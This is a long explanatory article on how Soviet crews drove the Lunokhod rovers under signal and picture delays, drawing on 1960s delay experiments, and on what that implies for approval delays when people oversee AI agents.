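# Driving Lunokhod 2 from Earth, and how much autonomy AI agents should have when human oversight is slow

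## The question, and the parts of a control delay

Lunokhod 2 was an uncrewed, eight-wheeled Soviet rover that explored the Moon in the first half of 1973. A crew of five drove it from a control room in Simferopol, in Crimea. It covered about 39 km, according to *Trundling Across the Moon*, an article by the camera team for NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter (LROC). The driver steered by a television monitor that showed single frames, "like a slide show" in the words of Smithsonian magazine's *The Other Moon Landings*, and each frame stayed on the screen for some seconds. The commander sat behind him with a button that could halt the rover. The rover kept rolling while each frame was on the screen, so by the time the two men noticed a rock, the rover was closer to it than the picture showed, and it would get closer still before a command from Crimea took effect.

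The crew's difficulty is a general one. When human responses arrive late, should a machine wait for them, move slowly enough that the delay does little harm, or decide for itself? Engineers have studied the effects of delay on remote control since the early 1960s, as Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues recount in *Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter on robots under human control. The question now also applies to software, because people give tasks to AI agents that can take many steps in the time a busy overseer needs to look at one. How far should such an agent act without approval of each step?

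### Teleoperation, supervision and approval

In teleoperation, a person commands the individual movements of a distant machine, as a child does when steering a radio-controlled toy car. In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits, a computer at the machine pursues the goals within those limits, and the person watches and intervenes when necessary. Someone uses supervisory control when they mark a room as off limits to a robot vacuum cleaner, start it, and free it when it gets stuck.

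Most real systems mix the two. Fong, Zumbado and colleagues (2013), in *Space Telerobotics*, describe a scale with joystick driving at one end and supervisory control at the other. Their example of supervisory control is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Engineers sent the rovers a sequence of commands each day and later received recorded data. Niemeyer and colleagues place "shared control" in the middle of the scale, where the machine adds some help to the person's direct commands. The Lunokhod crews worked close to the joystick end.

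An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) contrasts chatbots, which mainly respond to a user's queries, with agents, which turn a high-level goal into a plan and carry it out across websites, files and other programs. For example, an agent asked for a train ticket to a wedding would compare departures, fill in the form and pay.

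Per-step approval is a rule that a person must approve each of an agent's actions before the agent carries it out. A bank applies the same rule when it asks a customer to confirm every card payment on her phone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* includes "approver" among its five user roles, which range from operator to observer. Per-step approval resembles teleoperation in that no movement happens without a person. But a teleoperator originates each command, while an approver judges a proposal the machine has already made, and may do so quickly or carelessly.

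### Five parts of one loop

Loop time is the time from an event at the machine until a human command that responds to it takes effect there. For a rover, suppose that the event is a crater coming into view. Five things then have to happen in order, and the loop time is their sum:

loop time = picture + signal to Earth + human judgement + signal to the Moon + execution

The first part of the delay occurs before any signal leaves the Moon, while the camera captures the scene and the equipment turns it into a transmission. If the camera takes frames at fixed intervals, a crater that comes into view between frames is captured half an interval later on average, and almost a whole interval later at worst. Processing can take longer than the signal's travel, even on a good link. *Space Science Opportunities Augmented by Exploration Telepresence* (Anderson, Adamo and colleagues, 2020) describes a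 2007 trial in which surgeons in Seattle controlled robots inside an undersea laboratory off Florida. The connection had an average delay of 70 milliseconds, but the device that compressed the video added up to a second.

Human judgement adds to the delay once the picture has arrived. Anderson and colleagues put simple human reaction times at 150 milliseconds for touch and 250 for vision, but those are times for noticing a stimulus. A driver who has to work out whether a dark patch is a shadow or a hole, and then tell his commander, needs far longer.

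Executing a command also takes time and can fail, because the rover's receiver has to decode it and the wheels have to respond. Smithsonian magazine's *The Day a Soviet Moon Rover Refused to Stop* describes, from a declassified technical report, how Lunokhod 2 kept moving after a stop command in February 1973 and halted only after the crew had repeated the command three times. The crew could tell that the rover was still moving only because the pictures kept shifting, so they learned of the failure through the same delayed link.

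### How much of the delay is distance

Only two of the five parts depend on how far away the Moon is. Together they make up the signal delay, the time a radio signal takes to travel. Radio moves at the speed of light, 299,792 km per second, and the Moon's average distance is 384,400 km:

384,400 km ÷ 299,792 km/s = 1.28 s one way

2 × 1.28 s = 2.56 s there and back

The Moon's distance varies between roughly 356,000 and 407,000 km over its orbit, so a radio signal takes between 1.19 and 1.36 seconds to travel one way. This is usually rounded to 1.3 seconds each way, or 2.6 seconds for the round trip. The round-trip delay can be heard in Apollo recordings. *New virtual approach to science in space* (ASU News, 2017) describes a gap of almost three seconds between a statement from the Moon and Houston's acknowledgement.

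A Lunokhod driver needed the picture to come down and the command to go up, which would take 2.6 seconds even if everybody and everything in between acted instantly. A delay of "a second and a half" covers only one of those legs, and overstates it, because the Moon is never that far away. In practice nobody acted instantly, and the reported delays are longer. Vyacheslav Dovgan, one of the drivers, estimates in Dovgan (2019), *We Don’t Need Reckless On the Moon*, that the delay in making decisions was four seconds or more on average. Anderson and colleagues give the communications delay alone as five seconds. The figures differ partly because they cover different parts of the loop.

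Control delay can depend only weakly on distance, as it did for two German robot arms in Earth orbit. ROTEX flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993, and Niemeyer and colleagues report a round-trip delay of six to seven seconds between the arm and its operators on the ground, more than twice the round-trip signal delay to the Moon. The Shuttle was only a few hundred kilometres up, which light travels in about a thousandth of a second. Relaying the signal through a satellite in geostationary orbit, some 36,000 km up, adds about half a second there and back, so most of the delay must have arisen in the equipment along the route. The later arm ROKVISS, mounted outside the International Space Station, used a direct radio link to its control station, which cut the delay to about 20 milliseconds, short enough for the operator to feel the forces on the arm.

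In the literature, "latency" can mean either the signal delay or something closer to the whole loop. Lester and Thronson (2011), in *Human Space Exploration and Human Space Flight*, measure latency from the human brain to the distant machine, yet hold that the speed of light sets almost the entire limit on exploring other worlds through robots. That is reasonable for Mars, because a signal's round trip takes from six to over forty minutes. For the Moon in 1973, it leaves out much of what the crew had to deal with.

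### What each answer costs

The price of waiting is easy to write down. In move-and-wait, the operator makes a short movement, then waits to see its result before making the next. Anderson and colleagues give the time to finish a task this way as

completion time = N × (t + T)

where N is the number of moves, t is the time one move takes without delay, and T is the delay. Dividing by N × t gives the slowdown, 1 + T/t. They take half a second for a quick movement and 2.6 seconds for the Moon, drop the 1 as an approximation, and conclude that work on the Moon takes about five times as long from Earth as on the spot. With the 1 left in, the answer is 6.2. With a delay of five seconds it is 11. The result depends just as heavily on t. If each move is a stretch of driving that takes ten seconds, a five-second delay makes the job only one and a half times as long. Waiting is expensive when the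 moves are short compared with the delay, and cheap when they are long.

A driver who would rather keep moving can slow down to limit the blind distance, which is how far the vehicle travels during one loop time (speed multiplied by loop time). *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies* (Litaker, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured this adjustment in NASA simulations of driving a future lunar rover from Earth. The studies tested round-trip delays of 0, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The nonzero delays were all well above the 2.6 seconds that the distance to the Moon requires. Average speed fell from 3.24 km/h with no delay to 2.56 km/h at 4 seconds, 2.03 km/h at 6 seconds and 1.76 km/h at 8 seconds.

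Multiplying those speeds by the delays gives distances of 2.8, 3.4 and 3.9 metres, excluding any time for the driver to think. The drivers slowed down as the delay grew, but not enough to keep the blind distance constant. At 3.24 km/h, the rover would have travelled 7.2 metres during the eight-second delay. The four speeds are not strictly comparable because they come from two studies. In one, eight people with about half an hour of training drove with delays of 0 and 4 seconds. In the other, two people with about three hours of training for each delay drove different routes at 6 and 8 seconds, using a display that predicted the rover's path.

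Letting the machine decide for itself removes the person from the urgent part of the loop. The rover can stop or steer around a rock as soon as its sensors detect one, so the loop time no longer determines how close it gets. This requires a machine good enough to make those decisions, and the person learns of the bad ones afterwards. There is little choice with a Mars rover. Niemeyer and colleagues explain that because the delay is several minutes, the operator defines the goal of a movement and the rover reaches it using its own sensors.

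### The same parts in an AI agent's loop

An agent under human oversight has a loop too, and its parts line up with the rover's.

| Part of the loop | Lunar rover | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The camera takes a picture and the transmitter sends it | The agent logs an action it has taken or wants to take |
| Travel to the person | Radio crosses from the Moon to Earth | A notification reaches the overseer |
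| Judgement | The crew studies the picture and decides | The overseer opens the notification, reads it and decides |
| Travel back | Radio carries the command to the Moon | The overseer's reply reaches the agent's software |
| Execution | The wheels turn or stop | The agent goes ahead, changes its plan or stops |

Signal travel time adds almost nothing to the delay in overseeing an AI agent. Light in optical fibre covers the 20,000 km to the far side of the Earth in about a tenth of a second. The delay comes from requests waiting in queues and overseers attending to other things. The Lunokhod crew sat at their consoles and had only to drive, but an agent's overseer may be in a meeting or asleep. A request that arrives at six in the evening may wait until nine the next morning, which is about 21,000 times as long as a radio signal takes to travel to the Moon and back.

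An overseer's response time rises steeply as requests fill more of her day. Suppose she needs a minute per request on average, requests arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. In the simplest textbook model of such a queue, the average time from request to answer is the handling time divided by the share of her time that is free. If requests fill half of her day, an answer takes two minutes on average. At 90 per cent it takes ten minutes, and at 99 per cent an hour and forty minutes, though she works as fast as before. Unlike the delay caused by the Moon's distance, an overseer's delay grows when agents send more requests, so requiring approval for each step can itself make approvals slower.

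The move-and-wait formula applies directly to AI agents. An agent that needs five seconds for each of twenty steps would finish in 100 seconds without interruption. If every step waits ten minutes for approval, the same job takes about three hours and twenty minutes. If the agent doesn't wait for approval, the counterpart of blind distance is the number of actions it takes before a human response can stop it. At five seconds per action, a ten-minute delay allows 120 actions. How much harm they do depends on what they are. Editing a draft 120 times does little damage if the old version survives. But a single irreversible action, one whose effects nobody can undo with reasonable effort or expense once someone notices them, may matter more than all the others. Sending a confidential file to the wrong address is an example.

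The comparison between rovers and agents is this reference's own and still needs testing. It is not an established finding of either field, though others may have drawn it before. The arithmetic of delay will hold for any machine that has to wait for a person, but it is less certain that remedies that worked for rovers will work for agents. A rover that stops on level ground in daylight is usually safe, and the rock in front of it will still be there when the next picture arrives. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them split between two systems while other people and programs go on changing them.

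## Experiments in driving and handling with a delay, 1961 to 1971

In 1961 NASA was planning a lunar mission, Project Prospector, on the assumption that a person on Earth could drive a vehicle on the Moon by television. James Adams, a graduate student in mechanical engineering at Stanford University, looked for measurements that would support the assumption and found few. He and a few other American researchers made such measurements over the next ten years, while Soviet engineers designed and built the Lunokhods. The Soviet designers may or may not have used this work, but they could have repeated most of it with a television camera and a loop of magnetic tape.

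### Following a line on a screen

Adams (1961), in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, explains that to steer well, a driver on Earth needs to know where the vehicle will be when his next command arrives, 2.6 seconds after the moment shown in the picture he is looking at. He can work this out in his head only by remembering every command he has sent in the last 2.6 seconds and adding up their effects. This becomes harder as he drives faster and the ground gets rougher. Adams put the whole delay on the command, because it makes no difference to the driver whether the delay falls on the picture or on the command.

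To measure how much a delay impaired driving, Adams simulated driving with two lines on an oscilloscope. One line represented a road and wandered from side to side in a pattern smooth enough to follow but hard to memorise. The other represented the vehicle, which the driver steered with a knob. A tape loop delayed the knob's effect on the screen by between a quarter of a second and six seconds. Two engineering students did all the driving, in five-minute runs.

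The students steered with the delay in two versions of the task. In the easier version, the road line showed where the vehicle should be when a turn of the knob took effect, so the student could follow the line immediately but only saw later how well he had done. In the harder version, he had to line up the delayed vehicle with a road he could not see in advance, as if tall obstacles hid the way ahead. Adams expected real driving to fall somewhere between the two.

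With no lag, the students could keep the vehicle on target at least half the time when the road moved at full speed. With a lag of 2.5 seconds, they could do so only at slightly under a quarter of full speed in the easier version and an eighth in the harder one. Under Adams's stricter standard of 80 per cent, the speeds they could manage were lower, but the lag reduced them by a similar factor. When the road moved too fast for the lag, the students lost control altogether. At half speed with a three-second lag, the vehicle at times swung left while the road swung right.

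Adams warned that these results were "not moon-mobile data". He had tested only two people on a one-dimensional display, and a good average score can hide a single large error that would wreck a vehicle. The experiment did show that a delay of a few seconds made the controllable speed several times lower, even with a clear display and a vehicle that responded perfectly.

### The Stanford Cart

Adams next built a vehicle, the Stanford Cart. It had four small bicycle wheels, electric motors, a car battery and a forward-facing television camera, according to *Stanford Cart* (Earnest, 2012), a history by a former executive officer of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. A long cable connected the cart to a console with a screen and controls for speed and steering, and a tape loop again delayed the steering commands. Drivers tended to oversteer. A driver who turns the wheel and sees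 nothing happen is tempted to turn it further, and then both turns take effect.

*Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay* (Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn, 1966) gives some of Adams's results for a speed of 2.7 feet per second, about 3 km/h. The driver kept the vehicle on course 98 per cent of the time without a delay, 85 per cent with a delay of half a second, 55 per cent with one second and 25 per cent with two. Two other groups tested driving in 1962, one with a 14-inch tractor on a model lunar landscape and the other with a Jeep between traffic cones. Both also found that performance fell under delays of 2.5 to 3 seconds.

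Earnest reports that with the lunar delay, drivers could not control the Cart reliably above about 0.2 mph (0.3 km/h), a speed at which it covered about 20 cm during the delay. *Effects of Time Delay in the Visual Feedback Loop* (Leslie, 1966) puts the limit ten times higher, at 2 mph (3.2 km/h), in later Stanford tests. Earnest's figure is for avoiding obstacles, while the later drivers followed a chalk line on a football field, but this difference may not explain the whole gap. Before the vehicle tests, Adams made a forecast for a course with obstacles about 15 feet apart, which works out at between 0.3 and 1.25 mph. It seems safest to conclude that the speed limit depends on how close together the obstacles are and how much error the driver can tolerate, as well as on the lunar delay.

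Paul Braisted, another Stanford student, tried to relieve the driver of the mental arithmetic. He connected an analogue computer to the steering wheel. It added up the commands of the last 2.6 seconds and drew a marker on the television picture where they would take the vehicle. The driver steered the marker, which responded at once, and the vehicle followed. Leslie reports that drivers could then go at nearly 5 mph on courses where the limit had been 2 mph.

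The gain looks smaller in the larger test by Leslie and colleagues, in which thirty people drove a simulator at 2 to 5 mph over ground that was flat, rolling, pitching or both. The marker improved their steering at every speed and on every kind of ground. On flat ground at 5 mph, however, drivers with the marker still wandered about seven times as widely as they did with no delay, compared with eleven times for drivers without it. Few of them thought it helped much. The marker also could not show them anything the camera had not yet captured. Earnest points out that the driver cannot avoid an unseen obstacle within the blind distance, which at 5 mph is nearly 6 metres even if he needs no time to think.

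In 1966 Earnest found the Cart unused and persuaded Adams to let the artificial intelligence laboratory have it for research on a vehicle that could steer itself by sight. Rodney Schmidt rebuilt its radio and television links and programmed a computer to drive it along a white line at about 1.3 km/h. Hans Moravec then worked on getting it around obstacles. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, Moravec (1980) recalls that watching pet lizards sway their heads before they pounced on a fly gave him the idea of sliding the camera from side to side to judge distance. In 1979 the Cart crossed a room full of chairs without human help. It took about five hours, because the Cart moved a metre at a time and then stood still for ten to fifteen minutes while the computer processed the camera's images. Those pauses were hundreds of times as long as the radio delay that Adams had built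 the Cart to study.

### Move-and-wait

Someone picking up a block with a robot arm can take as long as he likes, unlike a driver who has to keep up with a moving road. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell studied this kind of handling task at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), using a manipulator, a mechanical hand that copies the movements of an operator's hand at a distance. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), they timed a simple task and found that, under some conditions, they could use measurements that did not depend on the delay to predict how long the task would take with one.

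Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, extended this to more complex tasks. His manipulator could only move in two directions across a surface and open or close its grip. He tested delays of 0.3, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, by Leslie's account, and eight of his nine operators independently came up with move-and-wait, stopping after each movement until they saw its result.

Moving slowly without stopping works worse than move-and-wait, and Leslie gives Ferrell's reasons. Even at low speed, the operator has to keep track of everything his hand has done during the last delay. If he loses track, he corrects an error he has already corrected and makes a new one. Operators also found continuous movement more frustrating. With move-and-wait, the operator has nothing to keep track of, because the picture shows where the hand really is by the time he acts again.

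The price is time, and Ferrell's results make it predictable. In its simplest form the relation is

time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × delay

Suppose an operator needs eight seconds to put a peg in a hole when there is no delay, and has to stop and look six times when there is one. The job takes about 14 seconds with a one-second delay and about 26 with a three-second delay. In practice, each wait lasts slightly longer than the delay. This is the earlier formula N × (t + T) multiplied out, now supported by measurements. Ferrell found that N, the number of waits, rises with the logarithm of the ratio of the distance moved to the permitted error, so each halving of the permitted error adds about the same number of waits. If a tighter hole requires two more waits, the job takes two seconds longer with the one-second delay and six seconds longer with the three-second delay.

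With this strategy, waiting is harmless only if the hand, the block and everything around them stay still until the operator is ready to move again. Adams's students could not stop the road, so they fell behind whenever they paused. Even so, they often followed its smooth curves in a series of steps, and Braisted's drivers preferred to steer in bursts and then watch. Leslie saw this as a natural human tendency and suggested that designers of systems with long delays might build them to work in steps.

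Leslie also measured how quickly a road can change before a delayed operator can no longer follow it. His operators faced two rows of eleven lights and used a control to match the lower row to the upper one, where the lit position kept jumping. With no delay they could follow patterns that repeated up to about 0.8 times a second. For delays longer than a second, he and his colleagues give the approximate limit as

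f = 0.14 / T^0.7

where f is in cycles per second and T is the delay in seconds. For 2.6 seconds this gives 0.07, or one full cycle every 14 seconds. A delay of five seconds lengthens that to 22 seconds. A driver who cannot stop can therefore handle only a road whose bends come slowly, and the practical way to slow them down is to slow the vehicle.

### A hand with six degrees of freedom

Ferrell's device was too simple to show whether move-and-wait would suit a manipulator that people might actually use. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, a master's thesis that Sheridan supervised, Black (1970) tested the strategy on a manipulator with six degrees of freedom, which could move in three directions and turn about three axes, much like a human hand. Three students operated it while watching a television picture delayed by 3.5 seconds. Black produced the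 delay by running one tape through two video recorders, the first recording and the second playing back. He surrounded the operators with black drapes and played noise through their headphones so that they could not see the task directly or hear the motors.

The students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and placed a plate with a hole over a peg. Each task came in an easy and a difficult size. They completed 360 trials, half of them with the delay. Nobody had told them about move-and-wait, yet all of them used it. At first they moved too far in every direction, but they stopped doing so with practice.

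Completion time rose linearly with the number of waits, as Ferrell had found. The tasks took roughly ten times as long with the delay as without it. Black noted that the factor of ten was a coincidence of these tasks and this delay, but it shows how many waits ordinary handling involves. If a 5-second job takes 50 seconds with the delay, the extra 45 seconds amount to about a dozen waits of 3.5 seconds.

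With the delay, operators spent a larger share of their time positioning an object and a smaller share carrying it across the table. The plate task is the clearest example. For a peg half an inch thick, narrowing the hole in the plate from an inch to five eighths of an inch made little difference without a delay, but made the task take significantly longer with one. Black's operators had been making up for the flat television picture by quickly jiggling an object around its target until it looked right, which a 3.5-second delay made impossible.

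Waiting was also difficult because the operator had to hold his hand still for 3.5 seconds to keep the manipulator from drifting. Breathing alone could move it enough to spoil a precise alignment. Black recommended a brake that would lock the manipulator during each wait.

### The Marshall driving tests

Lunokhod 1, the predecessor of Lunokhod 2, was already driving on the Moon by the time anyone compared the two strategies directly for a lunar vehicle. NASA was about to send astronauts there with a car, and engineers at its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama wanted to know whether people on Earth could keep driving it after the crew left. To find out, Mastin, White and Vinz (1971) built a test vehicle from surplus electronics and parts from local car dealers, which they describe in *Remote Control and Navigation Tests for Application to Long-Range Lunar Surface Exploration*. The drivers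 sat in a trailer on a mountain top, about six kilometres from the field where the vehicle ran.

The tests used delays of 4, 6 and 8 seconds. Mastin and colleagues put the signal's round trip at about 3 seconds, and added time for confirming that a command had arrived, for slow television and for processing. Their delays were therefore closer to the whole loop time than those Adams tested.

Three drivers followed a marked line 214 metres long with two bends. The vehicle was about 2.4 metres wide, and it counted as off course when all four wheels were on the same side of the line. After 52 training runs, the drivers made 74 recorded runs. In self-paced driving, they could go as fast and for as long as they liked if they stayed accurate. They usually held a fairly constant speed and stopped only when they had strayed too far. In stop-and-go driving, the equivalent of move-and-wait for a vehicle,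 they were not told how long each command should last, and settled on about the length of the delay.

| Delay | Course departures in self-paced driving, compared with stop-and-go | Average maximum deviation per departure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | About 60 per cent more | About the same in both modes |
| 8 seconds | About 25 per cent more | 3.6 m self-paced, 2.7 m stop-and-go |

Stop-and-go was more accurate at both delays. At 4 seconds it reduced the number of departures but not their size, and at 8 seconds it reduced both. The 60 and 25 per cent figures each compare the two modes at one delay, so the drop between them does not mean that self-paced driving became safer with the longer delay.

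These results come from three people driving on a flat, open field, with a painted line to follow and no rocks or craters to hit. Mastin and colleagues called their analysis preliminary and asked for tests on ground more like the Moon's. They had also built a display that predicted the vehicle's position, like Braisted's, but did not have time to test it, and they warned that the display might cancel the advantage of stop-and-go. They compared the modes only for accuracy, so the tests do not show how much longer stop-and-go took. Drivers who are free to choose also do not all use stop-and-go. In the NASA simulations of 2023, Litaker and colleagues saw three different strategies at a delay of 4 seconds. At 6 and 8 seconds, drivers relied more on cruise control, and some set it to a steady 1 to 1.5 km/h.

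On a separate trip, the drivers had to find their own way. Mastin and colleagues gave them an aerial photograph of an area they had never seen, with seven targets marked on it, and had them drive by television to the farthest target and back. They found all seven on the way out, but on the way back they mistook one tree for another that looked almost identical, 45 metres from the right place. The journey covered 3.7 km and took about five hours.

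The vehicle was moving for only about 15 per cent of the five hours, or some 45 minutes. The rest of the time it stood still while the drivers panned the camera, compared the view with the photograph and worked out which way to go. The account of the trip gives no delay setting, so the other 85 per cent cannot be attributed to waiting for signals. Most of it was the time people need to understand a place they can see only through a camera. Driving twice as fast would have saved about 22 minutes.

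## How five people on Earth drove a Lunokhod

Lunokhod 1 rolled off its lander on 17 November 1970 and covered about 10 km in ten months. Lunokhod 2 followed in January 1973. Two crews of five took turns driving. *Soviet Lunas and Lunokhods* (Basilevsky, 2018) lists the same ten people and one reserve for both rovers. Alexander Basilevsky, a geologist, was deputy head of the science team in the control centre. Most detailed descriptions of the driving are about Lunokhod 1. The crews' methods probably changed little between missions, but the second rover had better cameras and could drive faster.

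### From picture to command

Soviet broadcast television sent 25 pictures a second, far more than the radio link from the Moon could carry, so the engineers used a slow television system, which Dovgan describes. It sent one picture every 3.2, 5.76, 10.88 or 21.12 seconds, and controllers on Earth chose the rate by radio command. Each picture stayed on the screen until the next arrived. The pictures were black and white, with 350 to 400 lines instead of broadcast television's 625, and were blurrier at the edges.

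The driver's screen measured 35 cm diagonally. At the drivers' suggestion, it was covered with a transparent film marked with a grid. Two black lines ran up from the bottom corners and met at the horizon, showing where the left and right wheels would go. Lines across them marked distances of 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres from the rover. If a stone appeared between the wheel lines at the 4-metre mark, the driver knew it was in his way and 4 metres off. The grid was accurate only when the rover was level, so on a slope he had to allow for the tilt. He could usually see the ground clearly up to 8 or 9 metres away, but details blurred together beyond that.

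The driver then reported the distance, shape and size of each obstacle and proposed a route. The whole crew could hear him. The commander had a screen with the same grid, so he could check the driver's reading before deciding.

*Lunokhod-1 Soviet Lunar Surface Vehicle* (Kassel, 1971), a report by the American research institute RAND, compiled from Soviet publications, gives an example of the next steps. The driver judges that the next 6 or 7 metres are safe, and the commander orders "first speed forward". The driver pushes a lever forward one notch and presses a button on top of it with his thumb. The rover starts only if he does both. He keeps a finger of his left hand on a red brake button.

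One panel lit up when the driver sent a command, and another lit up when the rover reported that it had carried it out. Dovgan says this confirmation took 4.1 seconds to arrive, including 2.6 seconds for the signal's round trip. *General Methodology for the Joint Use of Operator and Automatic Control of Lunar Rover Motion* (2017) attributes the rest to the equipment, and gives 4.1 seconds as the shortest time before the crew could send another command. It was written by Buslaev, Vorontsov and colleagues, who were engineers at NPO Lavochkin, the company that built the Lunokhods.

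To stop, the driver moved the lever to neutral. The word "stop" appeared at once, and a second "stop" appeared when the confirmation came. Until then he could not tell whether the command had worked. If it had failed, a rover moving at 2 km/h would have gone another 2.3 metres by the time the confirmation was due. In February 1973 the crew had to send a stop command three times.

Steering worked the same way, from picture to command. The lever had positions for turns of 5 and 20 degrees, and equipment on the rover stopped the turn at the chosen angle. In Kassel's example, the rover reaches the edge of a crater, and the driver backs away, orders a 20-degree turn and drives forward again. The driver also had to remember what had left the picture, because a stone could drop below the camera's view while it was still ahead of the wheels or in the path of a soil analyser that hung between the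 front two.

### How far the rover travelled before a command could reach it

Dovgan writes that at first speed, the lower of its two speeds, the rover could travel between 2.3 and 8.3 metres during the delay. He mentions this while describing how long a picture stayed on the screen, so the two distances seem to match the shortest and longest picture times, 3.2 and 21.12 seconds. But picture time alone cannot explain the distances, because the rover would have needed two different speeds at the same setting. Covering 2.3 metres in 3.2 seconds requires 2.6 km/h, which is above the rover's top speed, while covering 8.3 metres in 21.12 seconds requires only 1.4 km/h.

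The distances make more sense if they cover the whole loop. Malenkov, in *Self-propelled automatic chassis of Lunokhod-1*, a history by an engineer who worked on the rover's wheels and brakes, also takes them from Dovgan, and describes them as the distance the rover could drive from one command to the next. Suppose that the loop time is the picture time plus a fixed delay for everything else. The two distances then give both the speed and the fixed delay:

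speed = (8.3 − 2.3) m ÷ (21.12 − 3.2) s = 0.335 m/s, or 1.2 km/h

fixed delay = 2.3 m ÷ 0.335 m/s − 3.2 s = 3.7 s

The result is close to Dovgan's figure of four seconds or more for the signal, the decision and its execution. With four seconds, the loop time is 7.2 to 25.1 seconds. A rover at 1.2 km/h covers 2.4 to 8.4 metres in that time, almost exactly the range he gives. He also says that the drivers learned to make decisions with a delay of more than seven seconds.

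This reading is an inference, and the speed is its weak point. The web page *Lunokhod*, which draws on a 1993 book by the chassis designers, gives 0.8 km/h for first speed and 2 km/h for second. Kassel calculated 0.93 km/h for first speed from a run of 7 metres in 27 seconds. If the run was 6 metres, the speed matches the designers' 0.8 km/h, and Dovgan's distances would be nearly 50% too long. The blind distances below are therefore given for all three speeds, with a fixed delay of four seconds.

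| Time per picture | Loop time | Blind distance at 0.8 km/h | At 1.2 km/h | At 2 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 s | 7.2 s | 1.6 m | 2.4 m | 4.0 m |
| 5.76 s | 9.8 s | 2.2 m | 3.3 m | 5.4 m |
| 10.88 s | 14.9 s | 3.3 m | 5.0 m | 8.3 m |
| 21.12 s | 25.1 s | 5.6 m | 8.4 m | 14.0 m |

Since a driver cannot avoid an obstacle that he first sees inside the blind distance, driving without stops has to satisfy a simple rule:

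speed × loop time < distance the driver can see clearly

With a clear view of 8 to 9 metres, first speed satisfies the rule at the three faster picture rates. At the slowest rate, the result depends on which figure for first speed is right. The lower figure gives a blind distance of 5.6 metres, which leaves a margin, and the higher gives 8.4 metres, which leaves almost none. At second speed with the slowest pictures, the rover would travel 14 metres before a command could take effect, at least 5 metres past the ground the driver had seen clearly. Even with a picture every 10.88 seconds, the blind distance at second speed covers the whole clear view.

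Rearranging the rule gives a speed limit. For a view of 8 metres, it is 4 km/h with the fastest pictures and about 1.1 km/h with the slowest. The signal's round trip takes the same time in both cases, but it makes up 36 per cent of the shorter loop time and only 10 per cent of the longer one. The crew therefore had much more to gain from faster pictures than from a shorter signal delay.

Kassel estimated a safe speed of 0.7 km/h without counting the time each picture took. The estimate assumed that the rover could safely go 1 metre without control, and that 5 seconds passed between an event on the Moon and the crew's response reaching it. The 5 seconds came from Soviet publications and covered only the signal and human reaction. Adding the 3.2 seconds per picture at the fastest rate lowers the estimate to 0.44 km/h.

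Satisfying the rule did not make driving safe, because the driver could still overlook a rock or misjudge its size. The loop may also have been longer than these figures suggest. If the camera captured each picture in an instant and then took the whole interval to send it, a rock that came into view just after one picture would not appear until the next, which would add almost a full interval to the loop. At 1.2 km/h, the rover would travel almost 1 metre further in that time with the fastest pictures and almost 7 metres further with the slowest.

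The sources disagree on how often the crew used the slow picture rates. Kassel reports that the rate depended on the terrain and the rover's speed. *50 years of Lunokhod-1 and Lunar Roving Vehicle (LRV-1)* (Malenkov, Scott and colleagues, 2021) gives only one rate for Lunokhod 1's navigation pictures, three a minute, which is close to the slowest. If that was normal, the crew had little or no room to go faster than first speed.

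Malenkov recalls that the original specification called for a much faster rover, with a speed of 20 km/h and a range of 10,000 km. At that speed, it would have covered 40 metres even in the shortest loop time. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of the Soviet space programme, lowered the requirements when he visited the chassis designers in 1964. He pointed out that nobody knew how to control a vehicle from Earth, and asked for a range of at least 10 km at a modest speed.

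### Short runs and long stops

The crew could also limit the risk by ordering a run that would end by itself. In Kassel's example, the rover may move for no more than 27 seconds, so that it stays within the 6 or 7 metres the driver has judged safe. Because a timer on the rover ends the run, a slow response from the driver doesn't lengthen it. This form of move-and-wait works even when the blind distance at a steady speed would be too long, but it still depends on the driver having judged the ground correctly.

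The mission totals suggest that Lunokhod 1 was moving for only about 2 per cent of a typical driving session. In a 2020 anniversary article in NPO Lavochkin's journal, Dovgan and the engineer Alexander Moisheev give a total of 10,540 metres over 116 driving sessions, or an average of 91 metres per session. At first speed, the rover would cover that distance in four and a half to seven minutes. Kassel puts the average session at just under five hours.

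Some stops had nothing to do with the delay. The rover stopped every 15 to 30 metres to test the soil, and it also had to stop for some of its other instruments. But the crew also needed time to choose a path. On the first day, they sent the first drive command more than two hours into the session, after studying views of the landing site and lowering the ramps. Over the whole mission, controllers sent Lunokhod 1 24,829 commands, more than two for every metre it travelled, though many were for the antenna, cameras and instruments.

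### The five roles

According to Dovgan, one driver could not have handled all the information the rover sent back. The crew divided it so that the driver could concentrate on the picture and on four dials showing pitch, roll, heading and distance travelled.

The flight engineer monitored the rover's condition. Telemetry, the measurements from the rover's sensors, went to 32 recording racks in the control centre, each with a specialist who read the results. The engineer led these specialists and announced whatever the crew needed to know. According to Kassel, the driver relied mostly on his eyes on easy ground, but on difficult ground the engineer kept repeating the roll and pitch over the loudspeaker so the driver could follow them without looking away from the screen.

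The navigator tracked the rover's position and recommended a course. He used a gyroscope for the heading and counted wheel turns for the distance. The driven wheels could slip, so he corrected the distance using a ninth wheel that rolled freely behind the rover. When the rover stood still, separate panoramic cameras photographed the surroundings, the Sun and the Earth, and he could use these pictures to work out the heading more precisely. In January 1971 the crew tested this method by driving Lunokhod 1 back to its lander by calculation, without following its old tracks. NPO Lavochkin's journal reports an error of 30 metres at the end of a 3,593-metre route.

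The antenna operator kept the rover's narrow radio beam pointed at the Earth. Whenever the rover turned or tilted, the beam could miss the Earth and the television pictures would stop. From his console, he could rotate the antenna by set angles and move it up, down, left and right. Kassel's description of the equipment shows that commands from Earth reached the rover through other antennas. So the crew could still order a stop after losing the picture, though they could not see what was ahead of the rover.

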